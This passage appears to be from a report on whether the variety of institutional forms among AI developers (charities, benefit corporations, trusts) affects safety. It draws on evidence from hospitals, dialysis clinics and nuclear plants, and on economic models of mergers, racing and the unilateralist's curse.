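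Nonprofit hospitals in the more commercial markets were 4.8 percentage points more likely to offer open-heart surgery and 5.8 points more likely to offer MRI scans, both of which were profitable. They were 5.9 points less likely to offer HIV and AIDS treatment and 6.0 points less likely to offer emergency psychiatric care, both of which tended to lose money. For-profit hospitals showed no clear pattern. Government hospitals seemed to respond like nonprofits, but less strongly.

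Horwitz and Nichols found that nonprofit hospitals offer less unprofitable care where commercial hospitals neglect it, which contradicts the theory that nonprofits fill gaps. They prefer the explanation that a nonprofit hospital tries to provide as much care as it can without running out of money. If its for-profit neighbours attract the patients with good insurance, it has less money to spend on the others, and must add profitable services or drop unprofitable ones to survive. A hospital can therefore become more commercial even if its managers care about patients as much as before.

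Changes in the profitability of home health care give this explanation some support. When Medicare paid generously for it, from about 1993 to 1997, nonprofits were more likely to offer it if they had many for-profit competitors. After Congress cut the payments, nonprofits in those markets also withdrew from it more sharply. A permanent difference between cities would not easily explain both patterns. *Rural Hospital Ownership* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2011) later found a similar spillover in rural areas. It also found a direct effect of ownership, with rural nonprofits more likely than for-profits to offer unprofitable services.

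The main weakness is that most of the evidence compares different cities. When Horwitz and Nichols looked only at changes within cities, most of the results were no longer statistically significant, possibly because market shares changed so little. They acknowledge that the patterns can't establish cause and effect. They also measured which services hospitals offered rather than how safely hospitals provided them, so a patient who got an MRI scan might have been equally safe in either kind of market.

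The findings from nursing homes and hospitals are compatible, since nonprofits can raise standards where they are common and become somewhat more like for-profits where they are rare. If this holds in other industries, the effect of mission-driven organizations depends partly on how common they are, and a few small charities in a commercial industry may change little.

### Which findings carry over to AI

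The reasoning about thrifts applies fairly well to AI, since it depends only on who gains from a gamble and who pays when it fails. Suppose releasing a model would add $20 billion to the value of a $1 trillion developer but would also have a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. Even if the victims could take the whole company, the shareholders' expected loss would be about $10 billion, so the release would still be worth it to them despite the $50 billion in expected damage. A charity that owns shares in a developer has the same incentive unless its directors count harm to the public as well as the value of its shares.

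The nuclear evidence suggests that commercial developers will work hard to prevent accidents that interrupt their income. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files is bad for business, so its developer has good reason to fix it. The developer may lose very little when a stranger uses its model for fraud. Governments can strengthen the incentive to prevent such misuse by making unsafe conduct expensive. The US Commerce Department's order to suspend Fable 5 had that potential, but a single order under export-control powers provides far less oversight than a regulator that inspects every reactor.

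Konisky and Teodoro's findings suggest that public AI projects could have similar problems. A government would find it awkward to fine its own laboratory and even harder to close one it considered essential to national security. The laboratory's managers might also struggle to get money for safety work that no politician had asked for. These problems would be smaller if the regulator were independent of the ministry that funded the laboratory.

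The nursing home spillover probably transfers less well to AI. It depends on customers who want safer care for themselves or their relatives and can choose another home. The people most at risk from a dangerous AI model may not be its customers. Someone choosing a coding assistant has little personal reason to pay more for one that is better at refusing to help with biological weapons. Researchers could put some of the same pressure on developers by choosing where to work.

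The hospital spillover seems closer to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with ordinary corporations for the same business customers, and much safety work resembles an unprofitable medical service, because the people it protects don't pay for it. If rivals take the most profitable customers, even a well-meaning developer will have less to spend on safety. The retreat from pledges to pause fits this pattern, although Google DeepMind and Meta retreated too.

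### Where the comparison breaks down

The other industries have far more organisations to compare than AI does. Konisky and Teodoro were looking for a difference of about one percentage point in yearly violations. By a standard calculation, reliably distinguishing a rate of 11% from one of 12% takes about 16,000 yearly records for each kind of owner. Five AI developers of each kind would take about 3,200 years to produce that many. Detecting a gap between 10% and 30% would still take those developers about 12 years.

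Hospitals and nursing homes also serve local areas, so researchers can compare a city that has many nonprofits with one that has few. Researchers who study takeovers of dialysis clinics can compare them with similar clinics that kept their owners. The leading AI developers sell to much of the world, so researchers have no similar global market without Anthropic to use as a comparison. China's market is partly separate, but it differs from the American one in so many other ways that comparing the two would reveal little about institutional form.

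Regulators in these industries had also settled what counted as a failure long before anyone compared forms of ownership. A water utility fails if it exceeds the limit for a contaminant, and every utility reports under the same law. AI developers still disagree about how to test for dangerous capabilities, and most of what outsiders know comes from the developers' own documents.

The institutional forms in these industries also don't exactly match those in AI. No leading AI developer belongs to its customers, as a mutual thrift does, and none of the industries studied has anything quite like Anthropic's trust. Nonprofit hospitals can support themselves by charging for their services, while AI charities depend mostly on donors. A finding about nonprofits in health care may therefore not apply to LawZero or the foundation that controls OpenAI.

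The hardest problem is that the worst possible harms from AI may have no precedent. Reactor incidents are a plausible guide to reactor accidents because engineers understand how one can lead to the other. It is much less clear whether a developer with few minor incidents is less likely to lose control of a far more capable model. Financial history gives reason for caution, since Northern Rock operated as a bank for about ten years before it collapsed, and a study of its first nine years would not have revealed the danger.

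Most of this research also measures averages. Across thousands of water utilities, harm rises in proportion to the average rate of violations. An average is much less informative about AI, where one reckless developer could cause most of the damage.

None of these studies tested the learning effect. American nuclear operators have learned from one another, though not from differences in ownership. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up a nonprofit institute that inspects their reactors and spreads good practice. It can do this because the reactors are similar and their owners, who rarely compete for the same customers, let its inspectors in.

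## Is AI losing useful variety through selection and merger?

AI developers still use unusual legal forms. Several of the best-known are public benefit corporations, and founders keep starting more of them. But no charity now trains leading models on donations, and no leading developer still caps its investors' profits. How much these losses matter depends on whether those arrangements changed any decisions, and whether anyone else could have learned from them.

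### Who has entered and left since 2015

No public register lists AI developers by legal form, so any count depends on which developers it includes. This one covers 14 well-known developers founded in North America or Europe since 2015 and excludes public projects and divisions of older companies.

| Developer | Founded | Form at the start | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Charity | Added a capped-profit company in 2019; public benefit corporation under a charity since 2025 |
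| Cohere | 2019 | Ordinary company | Agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha in 2026 |
| Aleph Alpha | 2019 | Ordinary company | Agreed to merge with Cohere in 2026 |
| EleutherAI | 2020 | Volunteer group | Became a nonprofit in 2023 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Public benefit corporation | Added a trust; listed in 2026 |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Ordinary company | Google hired its founders in 2024 |
| Adept | 2022 | Ordinary company | Amazon hired its leaders in 2024 |
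| Inflection | 2022 | Public benefit corporation | Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024 |
| xAI | 2023 | Public benefit corporation within a month | Dropped the status in 2024; SpaceX bought it in 2026 |
| Mistral | 2023 | Ordinary company | Independent |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Company that has disclosed little about its structure | Independent when last reported |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Public benefit corporation | Released an open-weight model in 2026 |
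| LawZero | 2025 | Nonprofit | Won Canadian and German funding |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Public benefit corporation | Just started |

Three of the 14 began as charities or volunteer groups, five as public benefit corporations and six as other companies. xAI is no longer a public benefit corporation and, for practical purposes, neither is Inflection. OpenAI has become one, which makes four: OpenAI, Anthropic, Thinking Machines and Discovery Loop.

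Special legal forms are much less common among AI start-ups generally than among the well-known developers in the table. Of those 14 developers, 8 had a special form, but The Information found that only 4 of the 96 US start-ups in its database of generative AI companies (about 4%) were nonprofits or benefit corporations. The analysis probably dates from early 2024, because it includes xAI among the four, and the same outlet had revealed xAI's status as a benefit corporation on 26 December 2023.

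Many of the newcomers have similar origins. Anthropic, Adept, Inflection, xAI, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines all had founders who had worked at OpenAI or DeepMind or, in Elon Musk's case, helped found OpenAI. The founders of Cohere, Character.AI and Discovery Loop included people from other parts of Google. Fletcher and Vu Khan call the industry an "insular development ecosystem". Ten companies started by former colleagues may differ less in their habits than in their charters.

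The number of developers near the frontier has not fallen. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* judged that xAI and Meta were only months behind the leaders and that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company founded in 2023, was closing the gap. Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot all reached this level within a few years of being founded, and all could sell shares to investors. No charity or public project founded in the same period has come as close with a general-purpose model.

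### Mergers, listings and hired teams

The largest recent merger between model developers joins two ordinary private companies, so it removes a developer but not an institutional form. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) covers the September agreement between Cohere, which is Canadian, and Aleph Alpha, which is German. If we sort the 14 developers by their original form, the merger slightly raises the diversity index, from 0.643 to 0.651, because the most common form has one fewer member. The merger may still reduce other kinds of variety, such as the number of countries with an independent developer.

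SpaceX's purchase of xAI also changed little about who was in charge, since Musk controlled both companies. Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023, but Alphabet already owned both. An earlier decision at Google probably did more to reduce variety in the field. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, partly because its leaders thought that no single company should control such powerful AI, and that Google had refused. A frontier laboratory with some legal independence from a listed parent would have been a new arrangement, but a count of closures and conversions can't include it because it was never created.

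Stock market listings have so far changed how developers are funded more than who controls them. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. SpaceX went public in June and Anthropic in November.

Hiring deals are easier to miss than mergers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan along with most of the staff, and paid a reported $650 million, largely to license Inflection's models. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, as did Google with Character.AI in August. In each case the start-up continued to exist, so a list of acquisitions would omit these deals. Britain's competition authority still reviewed the Inflection deal as a merger, and cleared it.

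Inflection's case matters most here because it was a public benefit corporation. After most of its researchers left, its legal purpose still bound its directors but nobody at Microsoft. A legal form protects a mission only as long as the people and computers stay inside the organisation. Large companies can also recruit without a deal. For example, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

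### How investors select among forms

AI developers now raise more than donors usually give. OpenAI's early backers pledged $1 billion in 2015. Thinking Machines raised about twice that in its first funding round, and Anthropic's public offering raised more than 90 times as much. A company can also offer shares to its staff, which a charity can't.

Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, explains why investors favour standard companies. Venture capital funds expect most of their investments to fail and rely on a few enormous successes to cover the losses. For example, a fund might put $1 million into each of 20 start-ups. If fifteen fail completely, four return the original $1 million and one returns $60 million, the fund turns $20 million into $64 million. If every start-up had capped its investors' returns at ten times their money, the fund would have received only $14 million,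 a loss of $6 million.

A cap of 100 times the original investment, which OpenAI set for its earliest investors, would not have affected this fund. A cap low enough to change what investors want from the company would drive them away. Weiss adds that some of the most important investors in AI are technology companies, which may care more about selling computing power or getting early access to models than about the return on their shares. Capping that return would not change their other motives. Caps might even make investors less willing to pay now for later benefits, including those of careful safety work.

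Unfamiliar legal structures can also deter investors. Weiss cites an estimate that 85% of the start-up charters filed in 2022 followed one industry template. Investors look at dozens of companies for each one they back, so they may pass over a start-up whose documents need extra explanation. Benefit corporations received 707 investments between 2013 and 2019, equal to roughly 1.4% of the about 50,000 venture capital investments overall. Andrew Harper, a lawyer quoted by The Information, said that such structures "create friction for investors".

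These pressures are weakest for famous founders. Weiss points out that Anthropic's early funding rounds were ten to twenty times the usual size for that stage, and investors who badly want to join a deal will accept odd terms. This would explain why special forms are rare among AI start-ups but common among the leaders. It also suggests that these forms become harder to keep as a company needs more money. OpenAI's investors gained bargaining power this way, and reportedly used it to push the company further from its charitable origins.

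Anthropic's listing complicates the argument, because it raised a record sum while a trust and the founders controlled the board. Investors seem to accept limits on their votes more readily than limits on their profits. Future Nexus reports that investors put $2 billion into Thinking Machines before it had disclosed a product, even though its founder, Mira Murati, has a board vote that outweighs all the others combined.

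If that pattern holds, the need for capital will eliminate arrangements that restrict returns, such as pure charities and tight profit caps, but allow arrangements that restrict investors' control. These can give control to either founders or independent trustees, but it has more often gone to founders.

New companies show that public benefit status is no great obstacle to fundraising, at least for well-known people. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news feed, cites a Financial Times report that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion in its first round. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, led by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, that wants to use AI to speed up science.

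### Can a merger narrow research?

Even a merger between two similar companies could reduce the number of ideas researchers try. American officials worried about this in 1998, when they blocked the merger of the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which would have left the US military with two suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems instead of three. The government paid for most of the research, so officials were less concerned about the amount of spending than about losing a source of designs.

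Letina (2016) models this problem mathematically in *The road not taken*. Several identical firms are looking for the same innovation. Only one of many possible approaches will work, and each is equally likely to be the right one, but some cost more to develop than others. Each firm chooses which approaches to develop. Firms that chose the right one then use the new technology to compete with each other, and the rest can't compete at all.

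A small version with invented numbers shows how a merger can reduce variety. Suppose there are four approaches, costing 4, 8, 15 and 21, and a firm that alone finds the innovation will earn 100. If nobody finds it, each firm carries on with its old product and earns 10 when there are three firms, 20 when there are two, and 50 when there is only one. The most expensive approach that a firm will pursue alone must satisfy

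cost ≤ ¼ × (100 − profit from the old product)

| Number of firms | Highest cost worth paying | Approaches tried | Chance that somebody finds the innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.5 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 75% |
| 1 | 12.5 | 2 | 50% |

A firm with fewer rivals earns more from its old product and so gains less by replacing it. Letina shows that, in the full model, a merger never increases either the variety of approaches or duplication. This result may not hold if the merger makes the firms more efficient. Fiercer competition between the same number of firms, by contrast, increases variety and reduces duplication.

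Gilbert (2019), in *Competition, Mergers, and R&D Diversity*, reaches a more qualified conclusion. He models diversity as the number of projects in the whole industry, each with the same independent chance of success. Mergers often reduce that number, but not always, and the effect shrinks quickly as the number of rivals grows. A merger that leaves two firms is therefore much more worrying than one that leaves nine. The harm can be large if the merging firms have big profits that an innovation would threaten. This could apply to a search company that earns most of its money from advertising and buys a developer whose assistant makes searching unnecessary.

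### The case for one large laboratory

An obvious objection to these worries is that a single company can pay several teams to try different things and stop them from duplicating each other's work. Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, ask why a company might not do this.

They begin with an older result by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, firms sell an identical product and compete so hard on price that an innovation is profitable only if exactly one firm has it. An extra research project is therefore profitable only if every other project fails, whichever firm owns them. This means firms care about the total number of projects in the industry, and that total is the same with two firms as with twenty, so concentration doesn't affect variety in this case.

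The result depends on extreme price competition. Farrell and colleagues also studied a market where several firms can profit from the same innovation. When a firm is added, each firm sells less and so gains less from cutting its costs, but more firms have a reason to try. In their numerical example, the total number of research projects peaks at four firms, while overall welfare, which also depends on prices, peaks at six. More competitors can therefore mean fewer research projects. Frontier AI has roughly half a dozen serious competitors and could be on either side of such a peak.

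Variety can also be wasteful. If patents let a firm block others from an approach, the firm may pursue a second approach only to keep rivals out. The public gains little from the extra project.

Layers of management are a better reason to doubt that one large laboratory would match several smaller ones. In Farrell and colleagues' simulations, 20% of proposed projects are good, and each reviewer approves a good project 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. If a company requires three approvals in a row, about 46% of the projects that pass are good, but only 22% of the good proposals get through. When reviews are expensive, extra layers can also reduce the number of projects or stop research altogether. In one version of their model, firms with fewer competitors choose more layers.

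If two independent laboratories each have one of these reviewers, and a researcher can take a good idea to either, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If the laboratories merge and both reviewers must approve, the chance drops to 36%. Keeping the laboratories separate also raises a bad idea's chance of acceptance from 16% to 64%. That trade is worthwhile when a failed experiment does little harm and a missed discovery would be a large loss, as is probably true of much early safety research. Training a dangerous model could do serious harm, so the stricter process may be better there.

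Another argument for merger is that developers often publish their safety research, so rivals benefit without paying. Suppose a project costs 15 and would be worth 10 to each of two developers. Neither will pay for it alone, but it would be worth 20 to a merged company, which would go ahead. This is consistent with Gilbert's finding that a merger can increase research when discoveries spill over strongly to other firms. The two developers could also share the cost without merging.

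It also matters which projects a merged company would drop. *Mergers and innovation portfolios* (Moraga‐González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, 2022) studies firms that choose between projects of different profitability and social value. It finds that whether a merger helps consumers depends on how much of each project's social value the firms can capture as profit. Developers profit more from making products reliable than from preventing misuse by strangers, so a merged company might move money from preventing misuse to improving reliability. A count of projects would not show that change.

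These models treat firms as identical apart from their size or choice of projects, so we can't use them to predict what happens when a charity merges with a company. Kern and Ackermann come closer to that question in *Shedding Some Light on the Dark Matter of Competition*, which draws on management research to argue that a merger between innovating firms can harm innovation by reducing the variety of organisations doing research. The effects on the acquired organisation are easier to study in health care than in AI.

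### What happened to dialysis clinics bought by chains

The independent share of American dialysis clinics fell from 86% to 21% over three decades as large chains bought them. *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 1,200 of these purchases using records of nearly one million Medicare patients.

They compared the same clinic before and after a purchase and, for many outcomes, the same patient. Following patients matters because a chain that had only started to treat sicker people might otherwise appear to harm them. The table gives the main changes, each relative to the level before the purchase.

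| Measure | Change after a chain bought the clinic |
|---|---|
| Dose of Epogen, an anaemia drug | 129% higher |
| Patients per employee | 11.7% higher |
| Medicare payment per treatment | 6.9% higher |
| Chance of going to hospital in a given month | 4.2% higher |
| Survival of new patients | 1.3% to 2.9% lower, depending on the period |
| Chance that a new patient gets a transplant or joins the waiting list within a year | 8.5% lower |
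| Chance that anaemia treatment keeps blood values in the recommended range | 5.1% lower |
| Chance that dialysis removes enough waste | 1.8% higher |

The clinics had adopted their buyers' practices. Medicare paid for Epogen by the unit, so larger doses brought in more money. Chains also replaced nurses with less skilled technicians and switched patients from one iron treatment to an equivalent brand that paid better. Eliason and colleagues estimate the extra cost to Medicare at about $302 million.

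Patients fared about equally badly whether or not the purchase made the local market more concentrated, so the identity of the new owner mattered more than the number of owners left. Dialysis patients rarely change clinics, mainly because travelling is hard, so clinics had never had to compete much on quality.

Independent clinics hadn't already adopted these profitable habits mainly because they didn't get the chains' discounts on drugs. An independent clinic that copied the chains' Epogen doses would have earned only 55% as much from doing so. There was also limited evidence that being bought by a chain changed nonprofit clinics more than for-profit ones, as we would expect if the buyer's purpose replaced the clinic's own.

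The size of some effects is uncertain. *Mergers and the Transference of Corporate Strategy* (2018), an earlier version of the study, used data from 1998 to 2010 and reported a 73% rise in Epogen doses. The results also depend on how Medicare paid clinics at the time. Decker (2026), in *Dialysis, Mergers, MASSIVE FRAUD, and Competition Policy*, notes that Medicare overhauled its billing system in 2011, so the same acquisitions might have had different effects later.

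Regulators often didn't review such purchases in advance. Wollmann (2020) explains in *How to Get Away with Merger* that most American mergers are too small to require reporting, and counts more than 4,000 clinics that dialysis providers tried to buy over two decades. A series of small purchases can transform an industry without any one of them attracting attention. AI's hiring deals are larger and better publicised, but they too can move a team to a new employer without an ordinary acquisition.

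The dialysis study suggests asking who the buyer is before counting how many AI developers remain. A team may become more careful after joining a company with strict testing, or less careful after joining a careless one. Outsiders would struggle to measure either change. Eliason and colleagues could follow individual patients because every clinic billed the same insurer, but nobody has comparable records of what Inflection's researchers did before and after they moved to Microsoft.

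### Which losses matter?

Losing an institutional arrangement does not reduce safety if the arrangement never influenced a decision. To be useful, an arrangement has to change who decides or what they aim for, and it has to operate at the frontier, where developers decide such things as whether to hold back a system that could break into computers. The learning effect also requires visible results and somebody able to copy the arrangement. The table applies these conditions to arrangements that developers have abandoned, kept or recently started.

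| Arrangement | Changes who decides, or their aims? | At the frontier? | Results visible? | Can others copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity paid for by donors: OpenAI until 2019 | Yes | Yes, at the time | Partly | Hardly, at today's costs |
| Profit cap: OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 | Doubtful | Yes | No | Legally, but investors resist |
| Benefit status with no outside guardian: xAI and Inflection, now Thinking Machines and Discovery Loop | Little | Close, at best | No | Easily |
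| Charity that appoints a company's board: OpenAI now | Yes | Yes | Partly | With difficulty |
| Trust that elects directors: Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Partly | With difficulty |
| Publicly funded nonprofit: LawZero | Yes | No | Yes, in published research | Yes, with a donor |

The donor-funded charity is the most serious loss. In February 2019, a month before it announced its capped-profit company, OpenAI said it would not yet release the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because people might misuse it. It released larger versions in stages over the next nine months. Outsiders could see and debate that decision, and other developers could imitate it. But as a charity with no product to sell, OpenAI gave up little revenue by waiting, so we can't tell from this episode whether it would have waited with billions of dollars at stake.

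The profit cap is a smaller loss. The idea was unusual, but OpenAI set the earliest cap very high, and nobody has shown that it changed a decision about safety. The loss of xAI's benefit status matters even less, since Musk would have controlled the company with or without it. Inflection might have become more informative had it lasted, but there is no well-known case from its nearly two years as an independent developer of its directors turning down something profitable because of its public purpose.

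Among the newer organisations, LawZero differs most from the rest of the field and publishes its reasoning, but it has no frontier model. Thinking Machines and Discovery Loop have a form that is common among famous start-ups. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever started, is hard to classify. It has said that its business model keeps safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", and Weiss thinks this might point to an unusual structure. If so, the company has disclosed too little about it for others to learn from.

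That leaves OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust as the two most useful arrangements. Both are still operating, but each is the only example of its kind at the frontier. If Anthropic's trust lost its powers, researchers would have no second case for judging whether its successes or failures came from the design or from the people involved.

Weiss gives some reason to think such arrangements are easier to replace than they look. The law allows much more variety than developers have used. An ordinary company can write a veto for an outside body into its charter. Delaware, where most American start-ups register, now also expressly allows a company to contract with its shareholders not to take specified actions without someone else's consent. A developer could therefore give an independent safety body a veto over releases without becoming a charity or a public benefit corporation.

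## Would fewer developers be safer?

If every frontier developer has some chance of causing a catastrophe, having fewer of them may be the simplest way to reduce the danger. It could also reduce competition, which gives developers a reason to skip precautions when they fear losing to a rival. But a smaller field would probably contain fewer institutional forms, so people who value variety need to show that its benefits outweigh the risk each extra developer adds.

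### Racing and precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this pressure. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

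score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. The higher µ is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team gains by cutting corners.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to it, where e is the team's enmity towards the others. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

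Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The easiest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. The teams all choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, rather than watching a rival win, is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But its AI is now riskier in the cases where it would have won anyway, at an expected cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

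se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en)

If µ is larger than en, where e is the teams' enmity and n is the number of teams, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), so doubling the number of teams raises it by as much as doubling their enmity.

The safety level a team chooses depends on what it knows about its rivals' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to be fast enough that the runner-up gains nothing by lowering its own safety to overtake it. With a lead of Δ, the strongest team can keep its safety level as high as Δ/e, up to 1.

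The table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas give when enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (µ = 1), two teams | Skill matters little, five teams | Skill matters a lot (µ = 6), two teams | Skill matters a lot, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

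More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, as would building trust between them. A single team would have no competitors and could choose complete safety.

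The teams in this model have no charters, owners or boards, but in practice these could affect enmity. A company with a public purpose might mind less if a careful rival won. Variety could also increase enmity, because a charity's directors might fear a win by a founder-controlled firm or a foreign national champion more than a win by another charity.

The model leaves out factors that would weaken the case for fewer developers. It assumes that customers and regulators never reward a team for being careful, and that a team that wants complete safety always knows how to achieve it. A real monopolist might be careless because it was badly run or had misjudged the danger. The model therefore gives stronger support to the claim that rivalry erodes caution than to the claim that a monopoly would be safe.

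### When one optimist is enough

Developers could also cause harm without being rivals. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone but disagree about what that is. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic person effectively decides for the group, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

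One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who introduced a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting and "a touch of home". Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose an action would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each developer estimates that value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. A single developer will wrongly think the action worthwhile about 16% of the time. If N developers judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

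1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

This is about 50% for four developers and 79% for nine.

Publishing a model's weights fits this pattern well, because one release is enough and nobody can reverse it. Eight developers might keep a dangerous model private while the ninth publishes one because it honestly believes that openness will help defenders more than attackers. Turning all nine into charities wouldn't solve the problem, since the developers in this example already have good intentions.

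The reverse problem arises when a plan needs everyone's agreement, because one developer's mistake can block it. If a joint pause had a true value of +1, and nine developers judged it with errors drawn from the same distribution, there would be a 79% chance that at least one refused. A smaller group would find it easier both to keep a dangerous model private and to stop together.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, defer to one another or demand a wider margin of benefit before acting alone. In one version of their model, each person in a group of two should act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply to their paper, likewise objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects all agents. Developers could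 in principle overcome the curse without merging, but a company that expects to earn billions from a release has little reason to set itself such a high threshold.

Acting alone can be valuable. A more critical reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform. A developer that published evidence of a danger its rivals preferred to play down would be acting alone too, and a rule that discouraged reckless releases might also discourage such warnings.

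### Weakest links and best shots

A distinction from economics helps show where extra developers add danger and where they add safety. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares ways that individual efforts combine into a benefit for everyone. Under a weakest-link rule, the community is only as well protected as its least careful member makes it, while under a best-shot rule, everyone gets the best result that any member achieves.

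One developer's failure could harm everyone, so avoiding a catastrophe resembles the weakest-link case. Finding a reliable way to control very capable AI is more like the best-shot case, since a method discovered by one developer could protect everyone.

The table assumes that each developer independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and either a 10% or a 30% chance of making a safety discovery. The last two columns combine these probabilities, on the generous assumptions that the discovery comes in time, the developer that makes it shares it with everyone, and it removes the danger completely.

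| Number of developers | Catastrophe, with no discovery | Discovery, at 10% each | Catastrophe, allowing for a 10% chance of discovery each | Catastrophe, allowing for a 30% chance of discovery each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 27% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| 9 | 16.6% | 61% | 6.4% | 0.7% |

If each developer has a 10% chance of making the discovery, adding developers still increases the overall danger. At 30%, nine developers are safer than one, but three are the least safe of the options shown. A moderate number of developers is therefore not necessarily a good compromise. Nine developers lose this advantage if they keep their discoveries secret or all try the same thing.

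Nine developers may not make nine attempts, either. Hirshleifer showed that the best-shot rule worsens the usual shortage of public goods, because people can wait for someone else to make the effort, while the weakest-link rule makes the shortage milder. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed these predictions. AI companies might similarly leave expensive safety research to one another. This is a reason to fund a developer such as LawZero, which doesn't have to earn back the cost of a discovery that everyone can use.

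Each AI developer adds its own risk, so any developer can lower the total by being more careful. If eight of the nine developers in the table removed all danger from their own work, the overall chance of a catastrophe would fall from 16.6% to 2%, even if the ninth changed nothing. This makes AI different from a pure weakest-link case, in which a developer achieves nothing by being more careful than the most reckless one. Developers have used roughly that weakest-link argument to justify making their safety pledges depend on what competitors do.

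### Failures that developers share

The table treats developers as independent, but developers with different charters may build AI in much the same way. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports how well Anthropic's models predict text, in response to similar figures from OpenAI. Both companies first train models to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good answers and actions. Developers also depend on some of the same chip suppliers and recruit from the same small pool of researchers.

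Suppose nine developers all rely on one safety technique, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes all nine fail. Each developer also has a separate 1% chance of failing for its own reasons. Its total risk is still about 2%, but the chance that at least one developer fails is now

1 − 0.99 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 9.6%

This is lower than the 16.6% for independent developers, because some failures now happen together, but the chance that all nine fail has risen from practically zero to about 1%.

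Whether shared methods make the field safer therefore depends on how much damage one failure does. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, shared methods reduce the danger in this example. If people could contain a single failure with help from developers whose systems still worked, the failure of all nine could be far worse, and technical variety would make that less likely.

Having more developers attempt a discovery also helps less when they share methods. If nine developers each have a 10% chance of success but all test the same idea, which works for all of them or for none, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 10%.

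Developers with different legal forms don't necessarily build technically different systems. A charity and a listed company that use similar data and training methods may share a blind spot that two teams inside one company avoid. LawZero, a nonprofit, is trying to build an AI without goals, which is a real technical alternative. But any protection against shared failures would come from the design, so a company that adopted it could provide the same protection.

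### A single Western project

The most drastic way to reduce the number of developers would be to merge them or close all but one. Davidson and Hadshar considered this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), a research note that treats nearly all Western development as American. They define a single project as one organisation that does all the initial training of the most advanced models, which would require substantial US government involvement.

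Merging Western AI developers into a single project would probably reduce racing among them, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition has some benefits too, since rivals examine each other's systems and may publish safety research to look more responsible.

The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Combining American computing power might give the United States a bigger lead, which would allow it to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by combining its own developers, and a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic. It would also be hard to pause a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China.

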